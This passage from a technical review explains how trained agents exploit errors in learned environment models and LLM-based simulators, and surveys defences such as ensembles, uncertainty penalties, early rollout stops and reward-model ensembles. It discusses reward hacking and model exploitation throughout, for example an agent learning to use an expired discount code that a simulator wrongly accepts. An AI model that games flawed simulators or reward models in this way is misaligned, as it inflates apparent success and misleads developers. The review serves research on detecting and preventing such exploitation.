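The simulator did better even though the same model, o4-mini, wrote the tools' responses and judged success. Li, Inan and colleagues suggest that this was because the simulator gave more informative feedback. The real software returned a short, fixed error message when an action failed. In one example, the simulator explained that a meeting would overlap with a lunch break, and the agent corrected its plan.

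An agent can therefore learn more from a simulator than from the environment it imitates, partly because the simulator behaves differently. This makes simulator errors harder to interpret, since the agent can still learn something useful from a response that the real software would never give. But a simulator can also accept a meeting that the real calendar would reject, and OfficeBench scores alone don't measure how often a false acceptance earned the agent a reward. Li, Wang and colleagues class this simulator, along with DreamGym, among those that describe digital environments in natural language.

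Simulators of some text environments may have few errors for agents to exploit. Li, Wang and colleagues also review Word2World, which studied simulators for five text environments and collected between 40,000 and 70,000 GPT-4o rollouts in each. The simulators predicted single steps with about 99% accuracy in structured settings such as ALFWorld (household tasks) and SciWorld (science experiments). Even there, small errors could add up over a long task, and websites are much more varied.

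The length of training may also explain why some experiments found no decline. Li, Inan and colleagues trained for 64 steps, and the comparison with live search in *Qwen-AgentWorld* covers 60. In *LOGIGEN*, the low-temperature agent was still improving with the unfamiliar customer at around 60 steps, and its retail scores didn't start to fall until it had trained about ten times as long. Steps in different experiments involve different amounts of data, though, so the step counts aren't directly comparable.

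## How do uncertainty penalties and ensembles work, and where do they fail?

Uncertainty-based defences try to detect an environment model's unreliable predictions and reduce the reward that depends on them. PILCO used a Gaussian process for a similar purpose, but most later methods use an ensemble of neural networks and treat disagreement among its members as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

### Why the members of an ensemble disagree

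In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) build an ensemble of five networks. They train each network to predict N transitions drawn at random, with replacement, from N recorded transitions. Some transitions therefore appear several times in a network's training set, and about 37% don't appear at all.

Where the data contains hundreds of similar transitions, all five networks train on many of them and learn nearly the same prediction. If a situation appears only once in the data, on average about three of the five networks train on it, and the others extrapolate from other transitions. If it never appears, a network's prediction there doesn't affect its training score, so the prediction depends on the network's random starting weights and on how it extrapolates from the rest of the data. Both vary between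 networks, so their predictions tend to differ.

Kurutach and colleagues train all their networks on the same data, without resampling. The networks differ only in their starting weights and the order in which they process the data.

Disagreement between the networks is different from randomness in the environment. Suppose a robot's foot slides a random distance between 0 and 10 centimetres on ice. With enough recordings, all five networks predict an average slide of 5 centimetres and a similar spread around it. On an unfamiliar surface, they might predict averages of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 centimetres. More data would bring these averages closer together but would not make the slide on ice more predictable. Each of Chua and colleagues' networks therefore predicts a mean and a variance. The variances represent randomness, and differences between the networks represent epistemic uncertainty, which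 comes from a lack of data. A single network's variance can't represent both because, as Chua and colleagues point out, it takes arbitrary values far from the data.

### PETS: averaging a plan over the members

Chua and colleagues use their ensemble in a planning method called PETS ("probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling"). At each time step, PETS generates many candidate action sequences and simulates each one 20 times. Each simulation follows the predictions of one ensemble member at a time, which PETS either redraws at every step or keeps for the whole rollout. PETS scores a sequence by its average reward over the 20 simulations, generates new candidates close to the best ones, and repeats. Like *Dream-MPC*, it then carries out only the first action and replans. After each trial in the real environment, it adds the new data and retrains the networks.

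Averaging the members' predictions weakens an error that only one member makes. If one member predicts a reward of 1.0 for a plan and the other four predict 0.1, the plan scores 0.28 and loses to a plan that all five members put at 0.5. But PETS does not penalize disagreement, so a plan for which three members predict 1.0 and two predict 0 scores 0.6 and beats the plan at 0.5.

On half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), two leading methods that don't learn an environment model. PETS matched PPO's final performance on all four test tasks in fewer than 100 trials.

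Chua and colleagues also compared four kinds of model. Ensembles that predicted both means and variances did best on every task except balancing a pole on a cart, and a single network that predicted only a mean did worst. But a single network that also predicted a variance generally beat an ensemble that predicted only means, so representing the environment's randomness seems to have helped at least as much as measuring disagreement between models. The published learning curves show the best reward reached so far, so they cannot show a later decline.

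### ME-TRPO: training across the members

In ME-TRPO, Kurutach and colleagues train a policy with an ensemble, and a randomly chosen member predicts the next state at every simulated step. A trick that depends on one member's mistake usually stops working when another member makes the prediction. Raising the temperature made tricks unreliable in the Doom experiment for a similar reason.

ME-TRPO also uses the ensemble to determine when to stop updating the policy. After every five updates, it estimates the policy's return separately in each member. Training continues while the return improves in more than 70% of members, which means at least four out of five. Suppose the five returns change by +30, +25, −5, −10 and −8. The average rises by 6.4, but only two returns improve, so the policy fails the test. ME-TRPO allows a limited number of further updates in case the policy recovers. It then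 collects new data in the real environment, usually 3,000 steps, and retrains every member.

When Kurutach and colleagues trained a policy in a single learned model of a simulated swimming task, its estimated return rose while its real return fell. Their ensemble method, ME-TRPO, matched the performance of model-free methods on six simulated tasks with about 100 times less real data. Performance kept improving as they increased the number of models from 1 to 5, 10 and 20, especially on the harder tasks.

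The method of combining the ensemble members also mattered. Using the mean or median of all the predictions did not prevent overfitting, and on half-cheetah the policy deteriorated later in training. This is probably because averaging turns the ensemble back into a single model with fixed errors that the policy can find. Using the same member for a whole rollout also left the policy able to exploit model errors.

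Using the ensemble's vote to decide when to stop training worked better than using the policy's true performance. Kurutach and colleagues explain that the true-performance rule was stricter and stopped training too soon, so the agent explored less and gathered poorer data for the next model. But ensembles need a lot of computation. Training a simulated humanoid took about 100 hours on one graphics processor, and most of ME-TRPO's running time went into fitting the networks.

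### MOPO: subtracting a penalty

PETS and ME-TRPO keep collecting real data, so they can correct some of their models' errors. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed set of recordings and can't test anything. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, designed a penalty for this setting. They replace the reward r for each simulated step with

r − λu

where u estimates how wrong the model's prediction might be, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

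Their justification starts with a quantity G, defined for a single simulated step. G is the value of the next state the model predicts minus the value of the next state the real environment would produce, where a state's value is the real return the policy would earn from there. When a simulator accepts an expired discount code, G is large and positive, because a discounted checkout page is worth more to the agent than a rejected code. Yu and colleagues show that the policy's simulated return exceeds its real return by exactly the discount factor γ times the expected discounted sum of G over the simulated rollout.

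Nobody can calculate G without knowing the real environment. Yu and colleagues therefore assume that u is at least as large as the prediction error for every state and action, and choose λ to convert that error into lost reward. It follows that

J_real(π) ≥ J_sim(π) − λU(π)

where U(π) is the expected discounted sum of u along the policy's simulated rollouts. The penalised return can then never exceed the real return, so a policy can't obtain a high score from the model's errors alone.

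The guarantee can require a large penalty. If rewards can reach 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the general formula gives a λ of 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 would cancel almost all of the largest possible reward for a step. In practice, Yu and colleagues estimate u from the variance their networks predict. This heuristic estimate may be too low, so the guarantee no longer holds and the developer has to choose λ.

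MOPO did well on D4RL, a standard set of offline robotics benchmarks scored so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists scores on 12 D4RL datasets. MOPO averages 70, compared with 36 for imitating the recorded behaviour and 62 for CQL, an offline method without an environment model. The penalty may not account for the whole advantage, since Yu and colleagues found that similar model-based training without it did surprisingly well on offline data.

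### A worked example of the penalty

Suppose λ is 1 and an agent can choose between three routes, each scored as a single step. The numbers are invented.

| Route | Simulated reward r | Estimated uncertainty u | Score r − u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Exploit | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Exploit, with uncertainty underestimated | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Good but unfamiliar | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

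Without a penalty, training would favour the exploit. With accurate uncertainty estimates, the penalty lowers the exploit's score to 0.50, below the familiar route's. But if the exploit's uncertainty is estimated at only 0.10, its score is 0.80, well above the familiar route's.

The penalty also rejects the good route, because u measures how unreliable a prediction may be, not whether it is too high or too low. Changing λ can't fix this, because the good route has the same uncertainty as the exploit and a lower simulated reward, so it always scores below the exploit. The exploit scores highest when λ is below about 0.86, and the familiar route scores highest when λ is above that. If the exploit's uncertainty is underestimated at 0.10, λ has to exceed 6 before the familiar route scores highest.

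A penalty can also give the right ranking without satisfying Yu and colleagues' guarantee. If the exploit really earns 0.20, like the expired code in the headphones example, its score of 0.50 is still far too high, but low enough to rank below the familiar route.

Choosing λ is difficult without real data. The developer can't pick the value that gives the highest penalised return, because a larger λ never raises any policy's score, so zero would always appear best. Testing several trained policies in the real environment would solve the problem, but offline training is meant to avoid such tests. Sims and colleagues therefore describe tuning such settings as particularly impractical in offline reinforcement learning.

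### MOReL: ending the rollout

MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published in 2020, ends a simulated rollout in a low-reward state when disagreement among the ensemble members exceeds a threshold. Training therefore teaches the policy to stay where the members agree. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes MOReL's implementation as similar to MOPO's environment model with this early ending added.

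Suppose a 20-step rollout earns 0.05 per step, for a total of 1. If the uncertainty is 0.40 at step 5 and zero elsewhere, a MOPO penalty with λ = 1 reduces the total to 0.60. Cutting off rollouts when uncertainty reaches 0.30 would instead end this one at step 5, so the policy would lose all the later rewards. If the uncertainty is 0.02 at every step, MOPO again subtracts 0.40 in total, but the cut-off removes no reward because the uncertainty never reaches 0.30.

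Yu and colleagues suggest that their softer penalty may have an advantage, since it lets the policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. Cutting off the rollout gives stronger protection against an exploit that needs just one false prediction, provided the ensemble members disagree about that prediction. According to *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, MOReL's main practical claim is that it doesn't need to cut all simulated rollouts severely short. A developer could also combine the two approaches by penalising moderate disagreement and ending the rollout when disagreement is extreme.

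### When penalties help for another reason

Sims and colleagues tested whether MOPO scores well on benchmarks because its penalties protect the policy from errors in its environment model. They replaced the learned model with the benchmark's true dynamics, and many of the policies failed completely. If the explanation were right, the policies should have done at least as well as before, because there were no prediction errors left to exploit.

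The table shows three of the nine datasets. The first two columns of scores are for MOBILE, the strongest existing method with an uncertainty penalty. The last column is for RAVL, Sims and colleagues' proposed alternative.

| Task and type of recorded data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
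| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

With a perfect model, MOBILE's score fell by more than 80% on five of the nine datasets. The result also applies to MOPO and similar methods. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so all their penalties become zero and their training procedures become the same.

The failure comes from combining short rollouts with a learned *value function*, which estimates the total future reward from a given state and action. Training adjusts each estimate towards the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The simulated rollouts start from recorded states and stop after a few steps. Some states are so far from the recorded ones that the agent can reach them only at the last step. Training uses the value estimates for these *edge-of-reach* states but never corrects them, because the rollout ends before the agent can act there.

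Suppose the value function wrongly gives such a state a value of 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, the state before it appears to be worth about 990, and the one before that about 980. The policy learns to head towards the overvalued state, and further updates spread the error. The agent exploits an error in its value estimates even though the environment model is perfect.

Sims and colleagues confirmed the cause in a simple two-dimensional environment. The policy improved at first, then began heading for edge-of-reach states and eventually ignored the reward. The problem disappeared when they supplied the correct values for just those states, which made up only 0.4% of the states the agent encountered.

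Training with learned models showed signs of the same problem. On one D4RL dataset, the value estimates grew so large that predicted rewards would have had to be around 100 million to justify them, but the predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones.

Uncertainty penalties can hide this failure because edge-of-reach states tend to be far from the recorded data, where ensemble members also disagree. A penalty on disagreement therefore discourages the policy from visiting these states, whether or not the model's predictions are wrong. RAVL addresses the problem directly by training several value functions and using their lowest estimate, which limits overestimation in states where training has not corrected them.

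This makes MOPO's benchmark scores weaker evidence that penalties prevent model exploitation, but it doesn't show that penalties can't prevent it. Sims and colleagues note that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks, so edge-of-reach is the main problem there. They suggest combining RAVL with an uncertainty penalty where prediction errors matter more. PETS avoids the edge-of-reach problem because it adds up predicted rewards without using a learned value function.

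### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree about it. Write the prediction of member i as

truth + b + eᵢ

where b is an error that all members share and eᵢ is that member's own error. The difference between members i and j is eᵢ − eⱼ, so b cancels out. Adding members gives a better estimate of how much their individual errors vary, but it reveals nothing about b.

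In the headphones example, five simulators trained on the same misleading pages might all predict a success rate between 89% and 91% for the expired code. Their disagreement would then be about 0.01, although the real success rate is 20%. Resampling the recordings doesn't help, because no sample can contain rejected codes that are missing from the original data.

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related weakness. A state and an action may each be familiar even though the agent has never tried them together. A network can then make a confident prediction from the familiar parts, and other networks in the ensemble may make the same prediction.

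Wen and colleagues tested this in a first-person maze by opening a door that had been sealed during training. A useful uncertainty score should be higher for views of the new room than for familiar views. For DreamerV3, a widely used agent that trains inside its own environment model, an ensemble of separately trained models gave the new view the higher score in only 21% of comparisons, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers explain that familiar-looking walls surrounded the new room, so the models made sharp predictions about it.

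The results were less consistent for a kind of ensemble that saves compute by adding several predictors to a single model. It scored 33% on two of the four agents tested, 59% on another and 83% on the last. Ensembles can therefore detect some new situations, but their reliability depends on the model they are part of.

### When a simulated rollout drifts back to familiar territory

The Dreamer family of agents, which includes DreamerV3, makes its predictions in compressed form, as the Doom model does. A list of numbers called a *latent state* represents each frame. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that ensemble disagreement can fall in these models while the real error grows.

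Researchers trained Dreamer's environment model on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs per task, and added an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next latent state. They then started 50-step rollouts in the learned model from the states where the networks disagreed least and from those where the networks disagreed most. To measure the error, they repeated the actions in the physics simulator and compared the agent's body positions there with those in the rollouts.

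The position error grew in rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar states. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states, while in the others it started high but soon fell to about the same level.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an *attractor*, a region of latent states towards which the simulated rollouts drift. The training data covers this region well, so the networks make similar predictions there, but the rollout no longer matches what the agent's actions would do in reality. For example, a simulated runner might stumble and then slip back into a normal stride when the real one would have fallen. The networks' predictions would still be similar at each later step, so the ensemble, which compares them only one step at a time, would not detect the error.

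Some of the drop in disagreement from unfamiliar states may be due to how the researchers selected them, since extreme values tend to be followed by less extreme ones. This selection effect can't explain why the error also grew from familiar states while disagreement stayed low. The evidence for the attractor is weaker. It comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, and Berger and colleagues describe what the plots show as observations, not definitive findings.

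The models also systematically overestimated rewards during these rollouts, although their reward predictions were accurate when they received a new observation at every step. Berger and colleagues suggest that the trained agent tends to do well in familiar regions, so drifting towards them makes a rollout look more successful than it should. A MOPO-style penalty would do little to correct this, because it depends on disagreement that disappears as the rollout drifts. However, Berger and colleagues did not compare policies trained with and without such a penalty, so its effect on real performance remains unknown.

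For comparison, they examined an ensemble that predicted a robot's physical state directly. Its rollouts from unfamiliar states became unstable, and its uncertainty stayed high. They suspect the problem in Dreamer comes from how it forms latent states, in which case better uncertainty estimates alone would not solve the problem.

### Measuring experience instead of disagreement

Wen and colleagues try to measure directly how much experience supports a prediction. Their Lucid World Model has a single network that outputs an amount of evidence for each possible outcome. The model's *doubt* about a prediction is 2/(2 + S), where S is the total evidence, so the doubt is 1% with 198 units of evidence and 50% with 2 units. They calculate that a standard DreamerV3 model implicitly gives every transition 198 units, even if the agent has never experienced anything like it.

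During training, one term in the objective pushes the evidence towards zero. Learning to predict recorded transitions raises it, but only for combinations of state and action that the agent has tried. Evidence should therefore stay low for untried combinations.

The model converts its estimated uncertainty at each step into a trust weight and multiplies these weights along the rollout. If the weight is 0.9 at each of ten steps, the product is about 0.35 at the end. As the product falls, training relies less on later simulated rewards and more on the learned value function. The product can't rise again within a rollout, so one uncertain step reduces the weight of all later steps, even if the rollout returns to familiar states. This should help with rollouts that start in unfamiliar states, but not with those where the estimated uncertainty stays low throughout.

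In the maze test, the new model's uncertainty estimate ranked the unfamiliar room correctly in 77% to 96% of comparisons, depending on the agent it was built into. Wen and colleagues also replaced the agent's actions with random ones during simulated rollouts. On DreamerV3, this raised the new model's uncertainty estimate to between 1.3 and 2.3 times its original level across four tasks. Disagreement within the less compute-intensive ensemble barely changed, at 0.91 to 1.04 times its original level.

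In a single navigation run, an agent that turned back when estimated uncertainty stayed high reached its goal in 190 steps, compared with 362 when it ignored the uncertainty. These experiments show that the method can detect altered surroundings and unusual actions. Preventing exploitation is harder, because the agent can also learn to exploit errors that the uncertainty estimate misses. Where trust in the model is low, the method also depends on a value function that may have its own errors.

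### Limiting where and how far the model runs

*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas into a framework for robots. The framework starts from a bound on how much the model can overestimate a policy's return. Like the simulation lemma, the bound depends on the rollout's length and the model's worst error, but it counts only errors in the region where the policy uses the model. The framework therefore allows long rollouts while the model remains reliable, instead of keeping them all short.

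It stops a rollout when the ensemble's uncertainty at the current step exceeds one limit, or when the total uncertainty since the start exceeds another. If the limits were 0.3 for a single step and 1.0 for the total, a rollout would stop immediately at a step with an uncertainty of 0.4, or after about 20 steps with an uncertainty of 0.05 each. The second rule catches an accumulation of small errors that MOReL's cut-off would miss.

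The framework also changes how the ensemble makes predictions. When a random member predicts each step, as in ME-TRPO, disagreement between members adds randomness that the real environment doesn't have. The framework's method, *Infoprop*, first combines the members into one estimate, giving more weight to those that predict a smaller variance, and then treats their disagreement as noise. If the combined estimate has a variance of 1 and the members agree perfectly, Infoprop leaves a randomly drawn prediction unchanged. If the disagreement also has a variance of 1, it moves the prediction halfway back to the combined average and records a remaining uncertainty of 0.5.

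Frauenknecht and colleagues report using this method to train the Mini Wheelbot, a small, unstable unicycle robot, to race. In each round, the robot collected data with its current policy. The researchers then retrained the ensemble on this data, improved the policy in many parallel simulations on a computing cluster, and sent the updated policy back to the robot. After 11 minutes of real driving, the policy substantially outperformed a conventional controller that plans with a model of the robot.

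This is strong evidence that a learned model can support training on real hardware, but weaker evidence that the uncertainty rules help, because every round also supplied real data that could correct the model's errors. Comparing these results with the same procedure run without the uncertainty rules would separate the two effects.

A second application, Dyna-SAuR, learns a safety filter alongside the robot's main policy. When the main policy chooses an action that could lead to a failure or to an uncertain region, the filter replaces it with the closest acceptable action. As the robot collects more data, the region where the model is reliable grows and the filter becomes less restrictive. Frauenknecht and colleagues report about 100 times fewer failures than with methods that only try to keep the average number of failures within a set limit. However, the filter does not strictly guarantee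 safety.

The framework assumes that the networks are flexible enough to learn the real dynamics and that their errors have no shared bias inside the trusted region. If all the networks make the same mistake there, neither stopping rule will detect it. Frauenknecht and colleagues also leave image-based latent models to future work, citing Berger and colleagues' evidence that these behave fundamentally differently from models that predict a robot's physical state.

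## Can these defences be carried over to language-model simulators?

MOPO subtracts a penalty from the simulated reward where its ensemble is uncertain, and MOReL ends the rollout there. Both methods require a numerical estimate of how unreliable a prediction is. A robot's environment model predicts positions and speeds, so the spread of several predictions can serve as that estimate, but a language-model simulator predicts a page of text, and there is no obvious way to define the spread of several pages.

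Suppose the shopping agent has entered a discount code and clicks "Place order". A developer runs the simulator five times from this point. Three of the generated pages confirm the purchase, and two show an error because the code has expired. The confirmations also have different order numbers and recommend different products. A useful u would depend on the split between success and failure and not on those details.

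*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to measure a language model's uncertainty, four of which could supply u. The table shows how much computation each of the four needs for a five-step rollout, with five samples or five simulators where the method needs them.

| Signal | Computation | Pages generated per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Measure how improbable the simulator found the words it wrote | 5 |
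| Disagreement in meaning | Sample several pages from one simulator and compare their content | 25 |
| Disagreement among simulators | Get a page from each of several simulators and compare their content | 25 |
| Stated confidence | Ask the simulator how likely its page is to be right | 5, plus 5 short answers |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes a page one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability p. The simplest u is the average of −ln p over the page's tokens, which is higher when the model assigns them lower probabilities.

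The words that matter barely affect this average. Suppose a page has 600 tokens, and the simulator gives each a probability of 0.98 except the one that determines whether the page shows a confirmation or an error, which gets 0.6. The average is 0.0210. If that token had also been given 0.98, the average would have been 0.0202.

Harmless details can have a much larger effect. An order number with eight random digits adds 18.4 to the page's total, while the decisive token adds only 0.5. The confirmation would look less reliable than the error message just because it contains an order number. Lin and colleagues describe a related problem in which longer outputs accumulate a higher total. Dividing by length reduces this effect but does not remove it.

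A developer could look only at the probability of the decisive token, but many simulators reason before they write the page. If the reasoning concludes that the code is valid, the word "confirmed" follows with near certainty, so its probability no longer reflects the simulator's uncertainty about the code. Developers also can't see the token probabilities of some commercial models.

### Disagreement in meaning

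*Semantic entropy* measures how much sampled texts differ in meaning. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, gives the usual calculation. Sort K samples into groups with the same meaning, let pₖ be the share of samples in group k, and compute

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

For a three-to-two split, H is 0.67. Dividing by ln 5, the highest value of H that five samples can produce, gives u = 0.42. If all five pages agreed, u would be 0.

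It is hard to decide which pages have the same meaning. *HalluScan* groups two texts together if each implies the other. Two order confirmations that recommend different products fail this test, so five confirmations could form five groups and get the maximum u of 1. A better test would extract a few facts from each page, such as whether the order went through and what it cost, and compare only those.

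*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) argues for another criterion, that a simulated page should lead the agent to the same decision as the real page, whether or not the wording matches. The paper uses this criterion to train simulators, but a developer could also use it to group sampled pages. The grouping would then depend on the agent. If the agent has learned to always stop after clicking "Place order", the confirmation and the error would fall into the same group.

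*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) compares predicted and real states by converting each to a list of numbers that represents its meaning. This takes little compute and tolerates changes in wording. However, two long pages might have very similar lists even if one contains "code applied" where the other contains "code rejected".

The computation needed for sampling is a further obstacle. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), which uses uncertainty to steer agents on tasks that include a simulated shop, leaves out sampling methods because they need several generations at every step. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the samples needed for the same performance by 41% on average, for example from ten to about six. A developer could also save samples by checking only actions that might change something, such as placing an order.

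The main weakness is that a simulator can make the same mistake every time. In the headphones example, the simulator accepts an expired code 90% of the time. If it rejects the code the other 10% of the time, all five samples will accept it in 59% of cases (0.9⁵), making u 0. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* that a small number of simulated futures can miss unlikely outcomes.

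How much the samples disagree also depends on the sampling temperature. If one token decides between success and error with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 changes them to 0.98 and 0.02. The samples then rarely disagree, although the simulator has no more information than before. A developer who trains with a low-temperature simulator, such as the simulated customer that *LOGIGEN*'s agent learned to suit, would need to draw the extra samples at a higher temperature.

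Disagreement between samples can also fall after a mistake. Once a false confirmation is in the rollout, all five samples of the next page will probably build on it. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that a language model may generate text supporting its earlier false claim even if it can correctly classify the claim as false when given it separately. This would resemble the drift that Berger and colleagues found in Dreamer.

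### Disagreement among simulators

An ensemble of simulators can help separate randomness in the shop from a lack of data, which samples from a single simulator can't do. Lin and colleagues give the standard formula, in which total uncertainty is the average uncertainty within each model plus the disagreement between models.

The five pages could come from either of the following ensembles.

| Five simulators | Total uncertainty | Within simulators | Between simulators |
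|---|---|---|---|
| Each predicts success with probability 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Three always predict success, two always predict an error | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

In the first row, the shop might really be unpredictable, perhaps because the headphones sell out in 40% of cases. In the second, at least some of the simulators must be wrong. But one page from each of the five simulators could split three to two in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, a developer would need several pages from each simulator. Five from each would make 125 pages for a five-step rollout.

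Differences in format can make simulators appear to disagree when their predictions match in substance. When Liu and colleagues tested simulated tools on calls that should fail, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the exact response only 15% of the time, although it always predicted the stored data correctly. It usually wrote the right message but left out the structure around it. An ensemble that compared raw text would register this as serious disagreement.

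Shared errors are harder to deal with because they leave no disagreement to measure. In Liu and colleagues' one-time password example, three models from different companies (DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5) all updated the same three values and missed the same two. Five copies of one model, each fine-tuned on a different sample of recordings, would presumably share even more errors.

Simulators can also all produce the correct page while getting the stored data behind it wrong, as most of the models did in the password example. If a simulator generates a correct order confirmation but leaves the items in the cart, comparing confirmation pages will not reveal the mistake.

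### Stated confidence

The method that needs the least computation is to prompt the simulator, after it writes a page, for the probability that the real shop would show that page. This works with any model and adds only a few words per step.

Lin and colleagues report that language models tend to state their confidence as high, round numbers, and that training on human preferences can make the overconfidence worse. They also cite evidence that stated confidence shifts towards what the other party seems to want. This could be a serious weakness during training, because a note claiming that support has approved the discount might raise the simulator's confidence as well as lower the simulated price. Training would then reward the agent for phrases that lower u.

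### What each defence would do with the five pages

Suppose the order page is the last one in the rollout, and the judge gives a reward of 1 for a confirmation and 0 for an error. The simulator picks one of the five pages at random to show the agent. The table uses u = 0.42 and a penalty strength λ of 1.

| Defence | Reward if the agent sees a confirmation | Reward if it sees an error | Average |
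|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Penalty | 0.58 | −0.42 | 0.18 |
| Pessimistic judge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Early stop with zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty makes this route less attractive than one that succeeds 55% of the time and on which all the sampled pages agree. But the penalty only works if the agent sometimes tries that second kind of route. Training methods like the one in *DynaWeb* compare each attempt's reward with the average for the same task. If all eight attempts end in the same doubtful click, each loses 0.42, the average also falls by 0.42, and the update is the same as without a penalty.

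A *pessimistic judge* reads all five pages and gives the lowest of their rewards. A single error makes the reward 0, so this defence gets stricter with more samples. With five samples in the headphones example, it would lower the simulated success rate of the expired code from 90% to 59%. The ordinary purchase would stay at 55% if the samples always agreed about it, so training would still favour the code. With six samples, the code's rate would fall to 53% and training would favour the ordinary purchase. The judge would also underrate orders from a shop that is really unpredictable. An order that goes through 95% of the time would pass all five checks only 77% of the time.

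An early stop ends the rollout when u exceeds a limit, such as 0.3. Stopping on the last page has the same effect as the pessimistic judge. If the doubtful page comes earlier, stopping saves the computation needed to simulate the rest, but the agent loses the chance to see the error and choose another seller. Instead of giving zero reward, the developer could discard the rollout, so that training neither encourages nor discourages the route. Discarding is safer if the agent already behaves well, but it won't correct an existing bad habit.

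Adding up uncertainty across pages can count the same doubt more than once. If page 3 shows the discount and page 4 shows the lower total, both depend on whether the discount code is valid, but the sum treats them as two separate risks. Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with two steps that both succeed or both fail on the toss of one coin. Multiplying the two 50% chances of success gives 25%, but the true chance that both succeed is 50%.

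### Do these signals track errors?

Lin and colleagues tested the stated confidence of agents rather than simulators. At every step, an agent gave the probability that it would eventually succeed. The researchers compared these forecasts with a baseline that used only the step number. Each score below is the chance that a step from a successful attempt gets a higher forecast than a step from a failed one, so guessing scores 0.5.

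| Agent and task | Stated confidence | Step number only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household tasks | 0.293 | 0.768 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions needing several searches | 0.591 | 0.562 |

The step number does well on household tasks because failed attempts tend to run close to the 50-step limit. Llama's forecasts were worse than guessing. The small difference on search questions may be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered the same questions, ranked its attempts better than the step number did, but it was overconfident at every step.

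Overconfidence was worst late in the household tasks. Over the last ten steps, Qwen's forecasts exceeded its real success rate by 42 percentage points and Llama's by 83. The agents' average stated confidence in their first mistaken action was about 85%.

These results are discouraging for stated confidence, but they come from agents predicting their own success, which is a different task from a simulator judging one page. Lin and colleagues review token probabilities, sampling and ensembles but do not test them in these experiments. Their baseline is still useful for simulators, because false content accumulates over a rollout and a signal that only rises with the step number could appear to detect errors.

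Kumar and colleagues offer more encouraging evidence that an accurate measure of uncertainty would be useful. They gave language-model agents access to a *belief*, a list of the possible states of the environment with a probability for each. In a household game, an agent could ask where an egg might be and get a list of places it had not yet ruled out. Access to beliefs generally helped the agents complete more tasks or finish sooner, and it helped more than a record of what they had already seen. When some places were much more likely than others, including the probabilities let the agents finish in fewer steps.

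A shopping simulator could similarly keep a 60% belief that the code is valid, instead of deciding again on each page. That would separate doubt about the code from randomness in the shop. Kumar and colleagues say that variation among simulated futures tends to mix the two. However, they wrote the beliefs by hand, using knowledge of how each game places its objects, and they did not train the agents. Nobody has such knowledge for most websites, and the experiments don't show whether an agent could learn to exploit a mistaken belief.

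### No known test in web-agent training

No one appears to have published an experiment that trained a web agent with a penalty for its simulator's uncertainty or with an ensemble of simulators. Such an experiment may exist under another name, but *DynaWeb* and the other training runs described earlier used neither defence.

The closest work on web tasks, *DreamPhase* (Hamidi, Ye and Plataniotis, 2026), uses uncertainty for planning. It simulates several possible futures with a learned model, scores them in a way that accounts for uncertainty, and filters them through a safety gate. The agent then receives a short note based on the best one. In the simulated shop WebShop, *DreamPhase* needed fewer than 10 real calls per episode, compared with about 40 for a search-based method, and took about a fifth as many irreversible actions. But the method doesn't train the language model itself, so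 the language model never goes through the many updates that could steer it towards the learned model's errors. The comparison with the search method also doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty score.

Other researchers use uncertainty in training, but they measure the policy's uncertainty rather than the simulator's. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) designs rewards that align an agent's certainty with whether its decisions are correct. This doesn't address errors in a simulator. If the simulator wrongly accepts expired codes, an agent that has learned to enter one every time is very certain of its decision, and the simulator marks that decision as correct.

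### What happened with ensembles of reward models

The closest tested parallel is in chatbot training. A *reward model* is a language model that learns from people's preferences to score answers. Developers train a chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, and the chatbot can learn to exploit errors in the scores. This is reward hacking, not model exploitation, but the proposed defence is the same. Several reward models score each answer, and training uses the average score, the lowest score, or a score reduced according to how much the models disagree.

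Coste and colleagues argued in 2023 that such ensembles effectively mitigate reward hacking. Later that year, *Helping or Herding?* reached a more cautious conclusion. It used preferences from human annotators instead of the synthetic labels Coste and colleagues had used, and found that the ensembles did not prevent several reward hacks that occurred in practice.

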